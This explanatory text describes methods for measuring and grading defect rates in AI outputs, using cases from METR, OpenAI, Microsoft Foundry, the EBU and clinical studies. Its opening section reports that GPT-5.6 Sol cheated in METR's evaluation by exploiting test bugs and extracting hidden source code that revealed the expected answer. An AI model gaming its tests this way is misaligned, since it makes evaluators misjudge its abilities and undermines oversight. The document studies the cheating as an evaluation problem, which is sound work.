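In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested under the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

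METR's standard practice is to mark such runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it discarded the runs instead, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate was over 270 hours, far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

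The same choice affects an ordinary failure rate. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks without cheating, fails 25 and cheats on 15. Its failure rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 25% if it counts as success and 29% if the evaluator discards those runs (25 ÷ 85). METR's estimates are much further apart, partly because a long time horizon depends on results from a few very long tasks.

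Counting cheating as failure suits a manager who needs the work done within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success may overstate that ability, because finding the answer in a hidden file is weak evidence that the model could do the work.

Discarding the disputed runs is neutral only if the model would have done about as well on them as on the remaining runs. It can also remove the most useful evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

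Any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success in all three estimates. METR also believes that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might find a different rate with the same model. To judge GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, METR relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

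When runs are disputed because of cheating or a broken test, an evaluator can calculate the defect rate under each counting rule. If the decision is the same under every rule, the dispute doesn't matter much. Otherwise, someone needs to read the runs or repeat them under tighter conditions before anyone relies on the result.

### The mix of requests

A failure rate also depends on which requests the evaluator chose to test. The operational profile is the mix of requests and conditions that a system meets in actual use, with their frequencies. If P(*x*) is the probability that the next request is *x*, and *f*(*x*) is the probability that the system fails on it, then

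P(failure) = Σ P(*x*) × *f*(*x*)

The sum runs over all possible requests. Zhao gives this formula for software that always responds to the same request in the same way, so *f*(*x*) is either 0 or 1. A language model may respond differently each time, so *f*(*x*) can take any value from 0 to 1. If *f*(*x*) is the probability of a defective output, the formula still gives the share of outputs that are defective.

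The housing association's date fault, for example, affects only visits in the first twelve days of a month. An association that spreads its visits evenly would have about 40% of its appointment letters at risk, while one that books every visit in the last week would have none. The two associations would have different failure rates with the same model and the same fault.

Many tests do not try to reproduce the operational profile. Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can fix their causes, from acceptance testing, which estimates how the system will perform in use. He compares them to driving practice and a driving examination. An instructor makes a learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, so the share of bad manoeuvres in those lessons is a poor estimate of the learner's everyday driving.

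A test that is good at finding faults can also mislead people about which ones matter. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each show up about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing a single fault that shows up every five years would prevent 0.2.

OpenAI builds its "production benchmarks" from difficult cases, although the name suggests ordinary traffic. The benchmarks measure the share of responses that do not break the company's content policies. On a new set about users who may be experiencing delusions, psychosis or mania, the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.273, so about 73% of its responses broke the policy. The October version scored 0.926, so about 7% of its responses broke the policy.

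OpenAI says in the addendum that it built these tests around cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. A journalist who missed this warning could wrongly report that ChatGPT had been giving disallowed answers to nearly three-quarters of users in a mental-health crisis.

The difference can be large. On the production benchmark for threatening harassment, about 29% of the October model's responses broke the policy. That is roughly 500 times the rate OpenAI estimated for harassment in ordinary use of the later GPT-5.5, 0.056% of conversation turns. The models and criteria differ, but those differences probably don't explain most of the gap.

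Building a test from an old model's failures can also exaggerate the improvement in a new one. Suppose two models each fail on 5% of ordinary requests, and their failures are unrelated. On a test containing only requests the first model failed, the first model fails every time and the second fails about 5% of the time.

This may have affected OpenAI's figures. Disallowed responses fell by about 90% on the mental-health set and 95% on a new set about emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI claims more generally that the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. These figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the larger reductions are on the sets OpenAI built from difficult cases.

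### Reweighting a test to match actual use

An evaluator can sometimes correct for an unrepresentative mix of requests. Suppose the housing association tests 50 letters about appointments and 50 about rent arrears, because it expects more trouble with the arrears letters. Two of the appointment letters and 20 of the arrears letters are defective, so the defect rate in the test is 22%. In use, 90% of the association's letters are about appointments.

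| | Appointments | Rent arrears |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the test | 50% | 50% |
| Share of actual use | 90% | 10% |
| Defective letters | 4% | 40% |

The expected defect rate in actual use is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40%, or 7.6%. The association can get the same result if it weights each tested letter by its type's share of actual use divided by that type's share of the test. Each appointment letter then counts as 1.8 letters and each arrears letter as 0.2, so the 22 defective letters count as 7.6 out of 100.

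Statisticians call this importance sampling. As Zhao points out, it lets the evaluator use one test both to look hard for faults in the difficult cases and to estimate the ordinary failure rate.

Zhao also gives an example with a real model. In an earlier evaluation, GPT-4o answered 90.9% of questions correctly on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Someone whose questions were 90% like the first test and 10% like the second would get a wrong answer about 13% of the time. If the proportions were reversed, the answers would be wrong about 41% of the time.

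If the association doesn't know its exact mix of letters, it can calculate the rate for a range of plausible mixes. If arrears letters make up between 5% and 20% of the total, the expected rate is between 5.8% and 11.2%. The association can decide without a more precise estimate of the mix if it would accept any rate up to 12%, or if it would reject any rate above 5%.

Reweighting works only if the tested letters of each type are typical of that type. If the association had filled its arrears sample with letters tenants had complained about, 40% would be too high for ordinary arrears letters, and reweighting would not correct it. OpenAI's production benchmarks have this problem, because the company chose cases partly for the failures they caused. Reweighting also can't supply a rate for a type of letter the association never tested.

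The types of test case also have to reflect how people phrase their requests. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A test that uses one tidy wording for each request could give the wrong defect rate even if its mix of topics is right.

The simplest way to avoid most of these problems is to draw test cases at random from recent requests, in the users' own words. This requires records, which a new product doesn't have and which privacy rules may restrict. A random sample may also include few rare requests with serious consequences, so an evaluator may need to add more of these and give each one less weight in the estimate. The profile can also change. If the association starts using the model for eviction notices, a rate based on last year's letters no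 longer describes its work.

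## Grading defects by severity

After choosing the unit and the cases, an evaluator still has to decide how serious a defect must be to count. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, defines the defect rate as the percentage of test cases that score above a threshold on a severity scale. For violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content, a language model scores each response from 0 to 7. The default threshold is 3, so a response that scores 4 or more counts as a defect.

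Suppose a developer tests 200 responses for violent content and gets the scores below. The last row shows the defect rate for each possible threshold.

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with this score | 120 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Share of responses above this score | 40% | 25% | 16% | 10% | 4.5% | 2% | 0.5% | 0% |

The default threshold of 3, which counts only scores above 3 as defects, gives a defect rate of 10%. Raising the threshold to 4 cuts the rate to 4.5%, and lowering it to 2 raises the rate to 16%. Someone who takes "a threshold of 3" to mean "3 or more" will also get 16%. If the developer has promised not to launch with a defect rate above 5%, the product fails at a threshold of 3 and passes at 4, so the developer should choose the threshold before anyone sees the scores.

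Microsoft suggests adjusting the threshold for fields that treat some content as more sensitive. A homework helper for ten-year-olds might need a threshold of 1, while an editing tool for crime novelists could reasonably use 5. Readers would then need the full distribution of scores to compare the two products' defect rates.

A very low threshold also flags text that has nothing wrong with it. Microsoft's "Low" band for hateful content, which covers scores of 2 and 3, includes text that defends a social group or describes its history factually. With a threshold of 1, a paragraph praising a persecuted minority would count as a defect. The lower half of this scale measures how sensitive the subject is more than how much harm the response does.

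Some of Foundry's other checks have no severity scale. Its test for security flaws in code only passes or fails a response, so a password left in the program counts the same as an error message that reveals too much technical detail.

### Building a scale from consequences

The classes on a severity scale should describe consequences. A scale for the housing association's letters might look like this:

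| Class | What happens if nobody corrects the defect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The tenant could lose their home, get hurt or lose money for good | The letter gives a date for an eviction hearing that is a week too late |
| Major | The tenant does the wrong thing, but someone can put it right later | The letter gives the wrong day for a repair visit |
| Minor | The tenant still does the right thing | The letter spells "colour" the American way |

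The examples, which evaluators call anchors, are most useful near the boundaries between classes, where graders are likely to disagree. Overstating a tenant's arrears by £2 in a letter may be a minor defect and overstating them by £200 a major one, but the grader also needs to know how to classify an error of £20. The same mistake can also belong in different classes. One wrong digit in a phone number is minor for a fax line but critical for the number used to report a gas leak.

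Graders have to ignore the chance that someone will catch the defect. If they mark a wrong date as minor because the editor always checks dates, the severity grade reflects the editor's skill as well as the model's mistake. The old severity figures will then be too low if the association later lets the software post letters without an editor. Graders should also leave repair time out of the severity scale and record it in its own column.

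An output with several defects normally gets the severity class of its worst one. The grading instructions should allow exceptions, because ten minor defects in one paragraph can make it impossible to follow, and the reader may then do the wrong thing.

Two studies from 2025 defined their most serious class of defect by its consequences. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) examined notes that a language model wrote from transcripts of medical consultations. It classed an error as major if the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

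The other study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), came from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters assessed how four AI assistants answered questions about the news. They rated an inaccuracy "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader, and "some issues" otherwise. The EBU gave them written and video briefings, with examples for each question of the difference between the two ratings.

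### Measuring agreement between graders

Before the main count, at least two people should grade the same outputs without seeing each other's answers. The share of answers on which they agree is easy to calculate, but some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

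A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

To check the reference answers in *InsClaimBench* (2026), a test of how well language models decide insurance claims, two claims experts independently made the same 5,416 true-or-false judgements. They agreed on 4,958, or 91.5%. One expert answered "true" 59% of the time and the other 63%, so they would have agreed on about 52.4% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.915 − 0.524) ÷ (1 − 0.524), or 0.82. A second pair of experts had a kappa of 0.81.

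The same method applies to severity grading, although these experts were not grading severity. Correcting for chance agreement matters more when one class is rare. If two graders each mark a random 2% of letters as critical, they will agree on about 96% of letters, nearly all of them letters that neither marked, but kappa will be close to zero. Grading mistakes on a rare class can also distort the defect rate.

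Severity graders should check their agreement at the threshold used for the defect rate. Microsoft compared automated scores with human ones on 500 texts for each type of content and on sets of images. It counted how often the scores matched exactly, within one point and within two points. Match rates were high for sexual and self-harm content and lower for violence and hate, though Microsoft gives no percentages. It attributes part of the gap to differences between the human and automated graders' guidelines.

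With a tolerance of two points, a human's 3 and the model's 5 count as a match, although the response passes on one score and fails on the other. A grader that scored nearly every response one point too high would almost always match the humans within one point, but would still raise the defect rate in the example above from 10% to 16%. Microsoft also notes that match rates tend to be higher when the samples are easy to label, such as when none contains anything harmful. A developer would learn more by comparing the grader's pass and fail decisions with those of humans on responses from its own system.

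If agreement is poor, the graders can discuss the outputs they disagreed on, rewrite the anchors and try again on a fresh sample. They should then leave the scale unchanged until the count is finished. Some disagreements will remain. In Asgari and colleagues' study, two doctors checked each note and a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled their differences. This gives each error one label, but it's still worth publishing how often the first two graders disagreed.

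### A separate rate for each class

After grading the outputs, the evaluator can report a defect rate for each severity class or combine the classes into one weighted score. Separate rates make it easy to see how much the severity threshold matters.

The EBU's journalists assessed 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, collected in May and June 2025. They found some issue in 81% of answers and a significant issue in 45%, so 36% had only minor issues. A newspaper could accurately report either 81% or 45%. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o when the answers were collected, so these figures don't describe the assistants of late 2026.

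The 45% also combines several kinds of problem. Significant sourcing issues affected 31% of answers, significant inaccuracies 20% and a serious lack of context 14%. The 45% is therefore more than twice the share of answers that were badly wrong on the facts.

The EBU's counts for each assistant show that changing the severity threshold can change how the assistants rank. The percentages below come from the journalists' ratings of factual accuracy, which don't include a separate question about quotations.

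| Assistant | Answers with any inaccuracy | Answers with a significant inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 46% | 16% |
| Gemini | 50% | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 51% | 20% |

Counting only significant inaccuracies, instead of all of them, moves Gemini from third to first and Copilot from first to third. Several of the gaps between systems are small enough to be due to chance, but Gemini's lead over ChatGPT on significant inaccuracies probably isn't.

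Gemini did by far the worst in the EBU's headline results, with a significant issue of some kind in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot. The reason was sourcing, where the journalists found significant issues in 72% of Gemini's answers, including answers that gave no direct sources. A publisher may well consider a missing link as serious as a false death toll, but someone who only wants to know the death toll would not, and might prefer Gemini.

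Asgari and colleagues' study of clinical notes also reports both levels. Doctors checked 450 notes for hallucinated sentences, and the transcripts for relevant sentences that the notes left out. The figures below for major errors, per note and as a percentage of all sentences, are calculated from the published counts.

| | All errors | Major errors | Major errors per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 191 (1.47% of note sentences) | 84 (0.65%) | 0.19 |
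| Omissions | 1,712 (3.45% of transcript sentences) | 286 (0.58%) | 0.64 |

About 44% of the hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of the omissions. Even so, the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The rate for major hallucinations was slightly higher because it was a percentage of the sentences in the notes, while the rate for major omissions was a percentage of the sentences in the transcripts, which had nearly four times as many.

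These totals cover 18 versions of the prompt and workflow, with 25 notes each, so they don't describe any single version. One version produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations, while another, with a revised prompt, produced only one. The revised version had fewer omissions of both kinds than the first but slightly more hallucinations, most of them minor. A developer who tracked only the total number of hallucinations might have rejected it.

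Few studies of medical summaries assess harm in this way. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies, cites a review of 30 of them in which only one analysed the risk that errors posed to patients. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Without severity classes, a hospital can't tell how much of that range comes from dangerous mistakes and how much from strict grading.

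### One weighted score

Translators have a well-developed way to combine severity classes, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). According to W3C's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) Community Group*, the web page of the group that develops it, the group's aims include updating MQM to reflect the effects of generative AI. Graders mark each error in a translation and give it a type, such as terminology or style, and a severity. The penalty is then

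penalty points = Σ (number of errors × type weight × severity multiplier)

The sum runs over every combination of type and severity. The type weight is 1 unless the evaluator changes it. Localazy's *Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)*, a glossary entry from a translation software company, gives the severity multipliers:

| Severity | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 |
| Minor | 1 |
| Major | 5 |
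| Critical | 25, or the translation fails automatically |

A common way to turn the penalty into a score out of 100 is

score = 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ number of words)

Under MQM, a translation of 1,000 words with ten minor errors, two major ones and one critical one gets 10 + 10 + 25 = 45 penalty points and a score of 95.5. Factory inspectors used similar "demerit" systems long before MQM. One classic version gives 100, 50, 10 and 1 points to four classes of defect, so its worst class counts twice as much as the next, compared with five times as much in MQM.

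A single severity-weighted score makes it easier to rank many systems. A developer who tests 30 prompts with three severity classes has 90 rates to compare, and few prompts will beat the others in all three classes. With one score per prompt, the developer can sort the list. The score also helps track trends, because critical defects may be too rare to show weekly changes, while the score also reflects changes in more common defects. People who compare separate rates by eye also weight them, but they don't state the weights.

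The main objection is that the weights are arbitrary, and they can decide the result. Suppose the housing association tests two systems on 100 letters each:

| | Minor defects | Major defects | Critical defects | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 4 | 0 | 80 |
| System B | 15 | 2 | 2 | 75 |

With MQM's multipliers, System B ranks above System A, although two of System B's defects could lead to tenants losing their homes. If a critical defect counted for 30 penalty points instead of 25, System B would have 85 points and System A would rank first. The ranking changes at 27.5 points per critical defect, and no one can determine from the letters whether 25 or 30 is the right number.

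The multipliers also imply that 25 minor defects are as bad as one critical defect, but few tenants would accept a wrong court date in exchange for 25 corrected spellings. Dividing by the number of words can also leave a grave error with little effect on the score of a long text. One critical error takes 2.5 points off the score of a 1,000-word translation, but only 0.25 points off that of a 10,000-word one.

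Averaging harm across errors can also hide a rare, severe one. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 hospital visits that used the older models GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, concluded that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. The average would also be low for a set of 100 errors in which 99 were trivial and one was a fatal dose.

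Comparing scores from different organisations is harder still. Slator, a translation-industry news site, reports that MQM's original scores were difficult to read and compare because thresholds varied between versions of the metric. Under a newer scoring model, evaluators calibrate the pass mark to what a client will tolerate. This makes a score easier to interpret for that client, but the client's tolerance is also a judgement.

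Recording the errors separately from the weights makes the problem easier to manage. In the translation program translate5, a language model can mark the errors while the software calculates the score from weights that the project manager sets. A reviewer can delete an error that was marked wrongly, and the score changes to match. If the association publishes its counts in each class, a tenants' group can apply its own weights and check whether the same system still scores best.

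The association could sensibly set a separate limit on critical defects and use the weighted score only to rank the systems that meet it. System B's better spelling would then count only after its court date errors were fixed.

### Frequent errors and serious errors

Developers often start with the most common type of error, which may not be the most serious. In *InsClaimBench*, models judge three parts of an insurance claim and then decide, in a separate request, whether the insurer should pay. For each part, the table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol got the payment decision wrong when it had also misjudged that part. The last column is calculated from the other two.

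| Part of the claim | Cases with an error | Share with a wrong payment decision | Wrong payment decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened and what caused the loss | 1,006 | 42.25% | 425 |
| Whether the policy covers it | 315 | 59.05% | 186 |
| Whether the contract and claimant qualify | 281 | 62.63% | 176 |

Errors about the event and its cause were by far the most common, but the least likely to accompany a wrong payment decision. A claims handler has more reason to distrust a decision after noticing an error about eligibility than after noticing one about the event. But event errors were so common that they accompanied more than twice as many wrong decisions in total as eligibility errors. A developer who multiplies frequency by severity would therefore look at event errors first.

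Fixing those errors would not necessarily prevent 425 wrong decisions. The model did not see its earlier judgements when it decided whether to pay, so the errors on the parts can't have directly caused the wrong decisions. A confusing case may have led to both. The last column also adds up to 787, but the model made only about 754 wrong decisions across all 3,780 cases, so some cases appear in more than one row.

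Event errors were the least likely to accompany a wrong decision for five of the six models tested. For Qwen3.5-27B, eligibility errors were less likely to do so than event errors (36% against 42%). The cases were synthetic, and real claim files have missing and contradictory documents, which might change the pattern. Every wrong decision also counts equally in the percentages, whether it concerns a small car repair or treatment for a critical illness.

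Ranking models by how often they err can also give a different order from ranking them by how serious their errors are. *Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 31 questions in Saudi dialect, many about idioms that mislead anyone who reads them literally. Native speakers listed the points a good answer should include, and scorers deducted marks for errors the model introduced, so a sufficiently misleading answer could score below zero.

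The scorers recorded 466 errors in the 124 answers. GPT-5.6 made the fewest, with 103, but its average score of 52.6% put it second to Kimi K3, which made 114 errors and averaged 53.1%. One answer kept GPT-5.6 out of first place. It scored −45% on a question about the *zubairiya*, a traditional sandal, while Kimi K3 scored 62%. If GPT-5.6 had scored zero on that question, its average would have been about 54%.

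This is only modest evidence, because half a point on 31 questions could easily be chance. GPT-5.6 also had the highest median score and came first when questions with more available points counted for more. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues say the ranking is the same under both kinds of average, but their results put GPT-5.6 ahead of Kimi K3 in the weighted average. They did not measure agreement between scorers, and experts chose the weights.

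An error count doesn't show how serious the errors are. GPT-5.6's 103 errors included 17 formatting errors and 6 hallucinations, while Gemini 3.7's 117 included 2 formatting errors and 18 hallucinations. Someone asking what a neighbour's remark means would probably prefer a badly formatted answer to an invented one.

### When developers grade their own systems

When defects are graded by severity, developers can easily improve their results by calling grave errors minor. The minor class is usually much bigger, so relabelling a small share of it can greatly change the number of major errors. Asgari and colleagues classed 286 omissions as major and 1,426 as minor. If a stricter grader reclassed one in ten of the minor omissions as major, the number of major omissions would rise by half, to about 429.

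The preprint of Asgari and colleagues' study lists all its authors as affiliated with Tortus AI, a London company whose note-writing system they were testing. There is no sign that they mislabelled anything, and their two-doctor review is more careful than most. But readers can't check the labels from the totals alone, so developers would be more credible if they published a sample of the errors in each class.

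Publishing the rate for all defects next to the rate for serious ones limits the benefit of relabelling. A developer who moves a defect from major to minor lowers the serious-defect rate but not the overall rate. Publishing both rates doesn't stop a developer from deciding that something is not a defect at all.

Blinded grading, in which graders don't know which system produced an output, reduces favouritism. The EBU hid the assistants' names from the journalists, so a journalist who disliked Gemini could not easily mark it down. A developer comparing an old version with a new one can mix their outputs in random order. Graders may still recognise a system by its style, and blinding doesn't correct for lenient instructions. For example, if the developer defines a critical defect as one that causes a death, blinded graders will report very few critical defects.

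For that reason, someone outside the company should approve the definitions and anchors before grading begins, and ideally do some of the grading. Outsiders can also have interests of their own. The EBU's journalists, for example, had some reason to judge the assistants harshly. They worked for broadcasters whose articles the assistants draw on, and the EBU argues in the same publication that publishers need more control over how AI companies use their work.

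The EBU had project teams check that every "significant" rating had clear evidence and was in the right class, which guards well against graders who exaggerate. When developers grade their own systems, the greater risk is that they understate severity, so an outside reviewer should concentrate on a random sample of the defects they called minor and the outputs they called clean.

Suppose a developer reports 10 major defects and 400 minor ones. An outside reviewer regrades 100 of the minor defects, chosen at random, and finds that 5 are major. That suggests about 20 of the 400 are major, so the true number of major defects is probably closer to 30 than to 10.

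## Measuring what it costs to repair an output

An editor at a housing association may have to go through a year of rent payments to correct one wrong sum in an arrears letter. Evaluators measure this work in several ways, most of which leave out the time it takes to find the defect.

### Timed corrections, estimates, edits and model calls

The most direct method is to time people as they fix defective outputs to meet the requirement. METR recorded some of these times in a 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reanalysed the data. After a colleague's review, programmers spent an average of 14.9 minutes per task on fixes when they could use AI and 9.7 minutes when they could not. The difference could be due to chance, and both figures cover only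 the defects that a reviewer noticed.

It takes less effort to ask someone who has read the output how many minutes a repair would take, but people are poor judges of working time. According to Lijo, the programmers in METR's trial misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

A third measure is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the corrected version. It is common in translation, where people correct ("post-edit") a machine's draft. Software can calculate it from the two texts, without anyone timing the editor. But it can be a poor guide to how long the repair took. Changing "3 April" to "4 March" is the same two-word edit whether the editor had the booking on screen or spent twenty minutes on the phone to the contractor. Moving a long paragraph takes a few seconds but can count as hundreds of edits.

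When a model does the repair, an evaluator can count the extra calls to the model or add up what they cost. The logs give exact numbers, but they don't include the time of the person who asked for the repair and has to check that it worked.

### Finding the defect

Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at Georgia Tech, argues that checking is harder to finish than writing. A writer usually knows when a draft is good enough, but a checker has trouble knowing when to stop, because they don't know whether the draft contains an error, where it might be or what it would look like. In *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors That It’s Erasing Any Productivity*, a news article about her argument, Wilkins (2026) concludes that AI is more trouble than it is worth. Her argument alone doesn't establish that, because the conclusion also depends on how long the checking takes.

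Lijo offers a simple model of checking time. If a draft contains a defect, the chance that a checker has found it after *V* minutes is

1 − *e*^(−*V*/*κ*)

where *κ* is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. In his example *κ* is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and a defect that nobody finds costs 600 minutes later on. Finding a defect therefore saves 590 minutes. A checker who wants to minimise the total should keep reading until another minute of checking saves less than a minute on average, which happens at

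*V* = *κ* × ln(*q* × 590 ÷ *κ*)

where *q* is the share of drafts with a defect. If 10% of drafts are defective, the checker should spend about 12 minutes on each one. Repairs then average less than a minute per draft, because about nine drafts in a hundred need one. Someone who timed only the repairs would record about 7% of the work.

The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that no draft has more than one important defect. But it shows why a tenfold improvement in an AI model can save far more checking time than repair time. If *q* falls from 10% to 1%, the best checking time drops by 11.5 minutes per draft, while repair time drops by less than one minute.

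A low repair time can also mean that the checker missed errors. Lijo tested this with a language model as the checker. It reviewed 40 short financial briefs, 12 of which contained a wrong figure, and could look up the correct figures one line at a time. When he told the model that 30% of the briefs had an error, which was true, it corrected all 12. When he told it that 3% did, it made about seven fewer look-ups per brief and corrected only three, so a log of repairs would have shown only a quarter of the errors.

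Every time the model missed a wrong figure, it had not looked up a line that would have exposed the error. The experiment used only one model, and its instructions stated the costs of checking, so the result is weak evidence about people. But a person who trusts a system too much could easily make the same mistake.

### Expected time per task

To decide whether a system saves time, an evaluator can combine review and repair into one figure:

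expected human time per task = review time + Σ (probability of repair class × repair time for that class)

Each term in the sum covers a class of outputs that need similar amounts of work. These classes may differ from the severity classes. Review time should include any time people spend writing instructions or waiting for the model. The evaluator then compares the total with the time the task takes without the system.

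Suppose an editor at the housing association takes 12 minutes to write a letter from scratch and 3 minutes to review a draft. One draft in five is defective, as before.

| Repair class | Share of drafts | Repair time | Average per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80% | 0 min | 0 min |
| Quick correction | 15% | 1 min | 0.15 min |
| Complete rewrite | 5% | 12 min | 0.6 min |

The expected time is 3 + 0.15 + 0.6 = 3.75 minutes, less than a third of the time it takes to write the letter. Rewrites are a third as common as quick corrections but take four times as much of the editor's time in total. If the editor has to trace every sum back to the accounts, so that a review takes 11.5 minutes, the expected time rises to 12.25 minutes and the model no longer saves any time, even though the defect rate is still 20%.

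The formula assumes that review catches every defect. If some escape, the evaluator should add the probability that a defect escapes times the cost of dealing with it later. Lijo does this for an experiment with management consultants, in which the researchers chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting finished faster than those without GPT-4 (26.2 minutes on average, compared with 37.7), but fewer of them got the right answer (60%, compared with 84.5%).

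GPT-4 saved 11.5 minutes per task and produced 24.5 extra wrong answers per hundred tasks. That is 47 minutes saved for each extra wrong answer (11.5 ÷ 0.245). If a wrong answer takes longer than that to correct, the consultants would have done better without the model.

### Review and repair in GDPval

GDPval is a benchmark of professional work from OpenAI. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, used a version of the expected-time formula on 220 of its tasks from 44 occupations. An expert took an average of 404 minutes to do a task, according to the experts' own reports, which other professionals checked. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes. The formula for one attempt is

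expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the review time and *H* is the time the expert takes unaided. The win rate *w* is how often graders preferred the model's work to an expert's. If the model's work doesn't win, the expert does the task from scratch.

For GPT-5, this gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as working unaided. The researchers also calculated the result for an expert who keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough. A figure below 1 in the table means the expert would be slower with the model.

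| Model | Win rate | Model alone | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o produced its work 327 times as fast as the experts, but reviewing that work would have slowed anyone down. Repeated attempts add to the delay, because the expert would have to review about eight drafts, at 109 minutes each, to get one winner.

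These models are now more than a year old, so the table illustrates the method better than it describes current systems. The weakest part of the method is the assumption that a draft that doesn't win must be completely redone. A draft can lose to an expert's work and still be usable, or need only ten minutes of editing.

Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the severity of GPT-5's failures, meaning the tasks on which it had lost to a human. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In another 23%, the expert disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's work. The remaining 48% or so were "acceptable but subpar", so the expert could have used the work as it was.

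If the expert redoes only the bad and catastrophic failures, the share of tasks redone falls from 61% to about 18% (0.29 × 0.61), and the expected time falls to about 185 minutes. GPT-5 would then make the expert 2.2 times as fast instead of 1.12 times. If the expert also spent an hour improving each acceptable but subpar draft, the speed-up would still be about 2. This calculation is rough because the 61% includes some ties.

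Lijo calculates that the speed-up must fall between 1.12, if every failed draft needs a complete redo, and 3.56, if repairs take no time. Even a perfect model that worked instantly could not exceed a speed-up of 3.7 (404 ÷ 109) unless the review got faster.

The review time is also uncertain because it comes from graders who were comparing two or more pieces of work on the same task. A grader has more to read than an ordinary reviewer, but can decide which piece is best without finding every defect.

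The formula also uses the average win rate and average task length, but the models won less often on long tasks. The tasks that people had to redo would therefore more often be ones that take a day or a week, so the expected time would be higher than the formula gives. An evaluator with enough data should calculate the time separately for short and long tasks and then average the results.

The researchers acknowledge that their estimate leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which make up about 3% of failures, or nearly 2% of all tasks. An expert who catches a wrong diagnosis only has to redo the work, but missing it may cause harm that no time savings would justify.

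### METR's estimates for 15 pull requests

Programmers propose changes to a project in a "pull request", which a maintainer reads and either merges into the main code or sends back. Merging is therefore a practical test of whether the work is finished. METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, compared this standard with automated tests and estimated how long it would take to make the work fit to merge.

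The researchers took 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects and had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to resolve each one. The agent passed the tests that the original programmers had written for their own solutions in 38% of its runs (± 19 percentage points). METR staff then reviewed one pull request for each of 15 issues and found that none could be merged as it stood.

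They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each one mergeable. For the four that passed the tests, the estimate was 26 minutes, and none would take less than 15. The original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours, or 78 minutes, to do the work.

The main problems were missing tests and documentation, which the automated tests don't check.

| Problem | 11 pull requests that failed the tests | 4 that passed |
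|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

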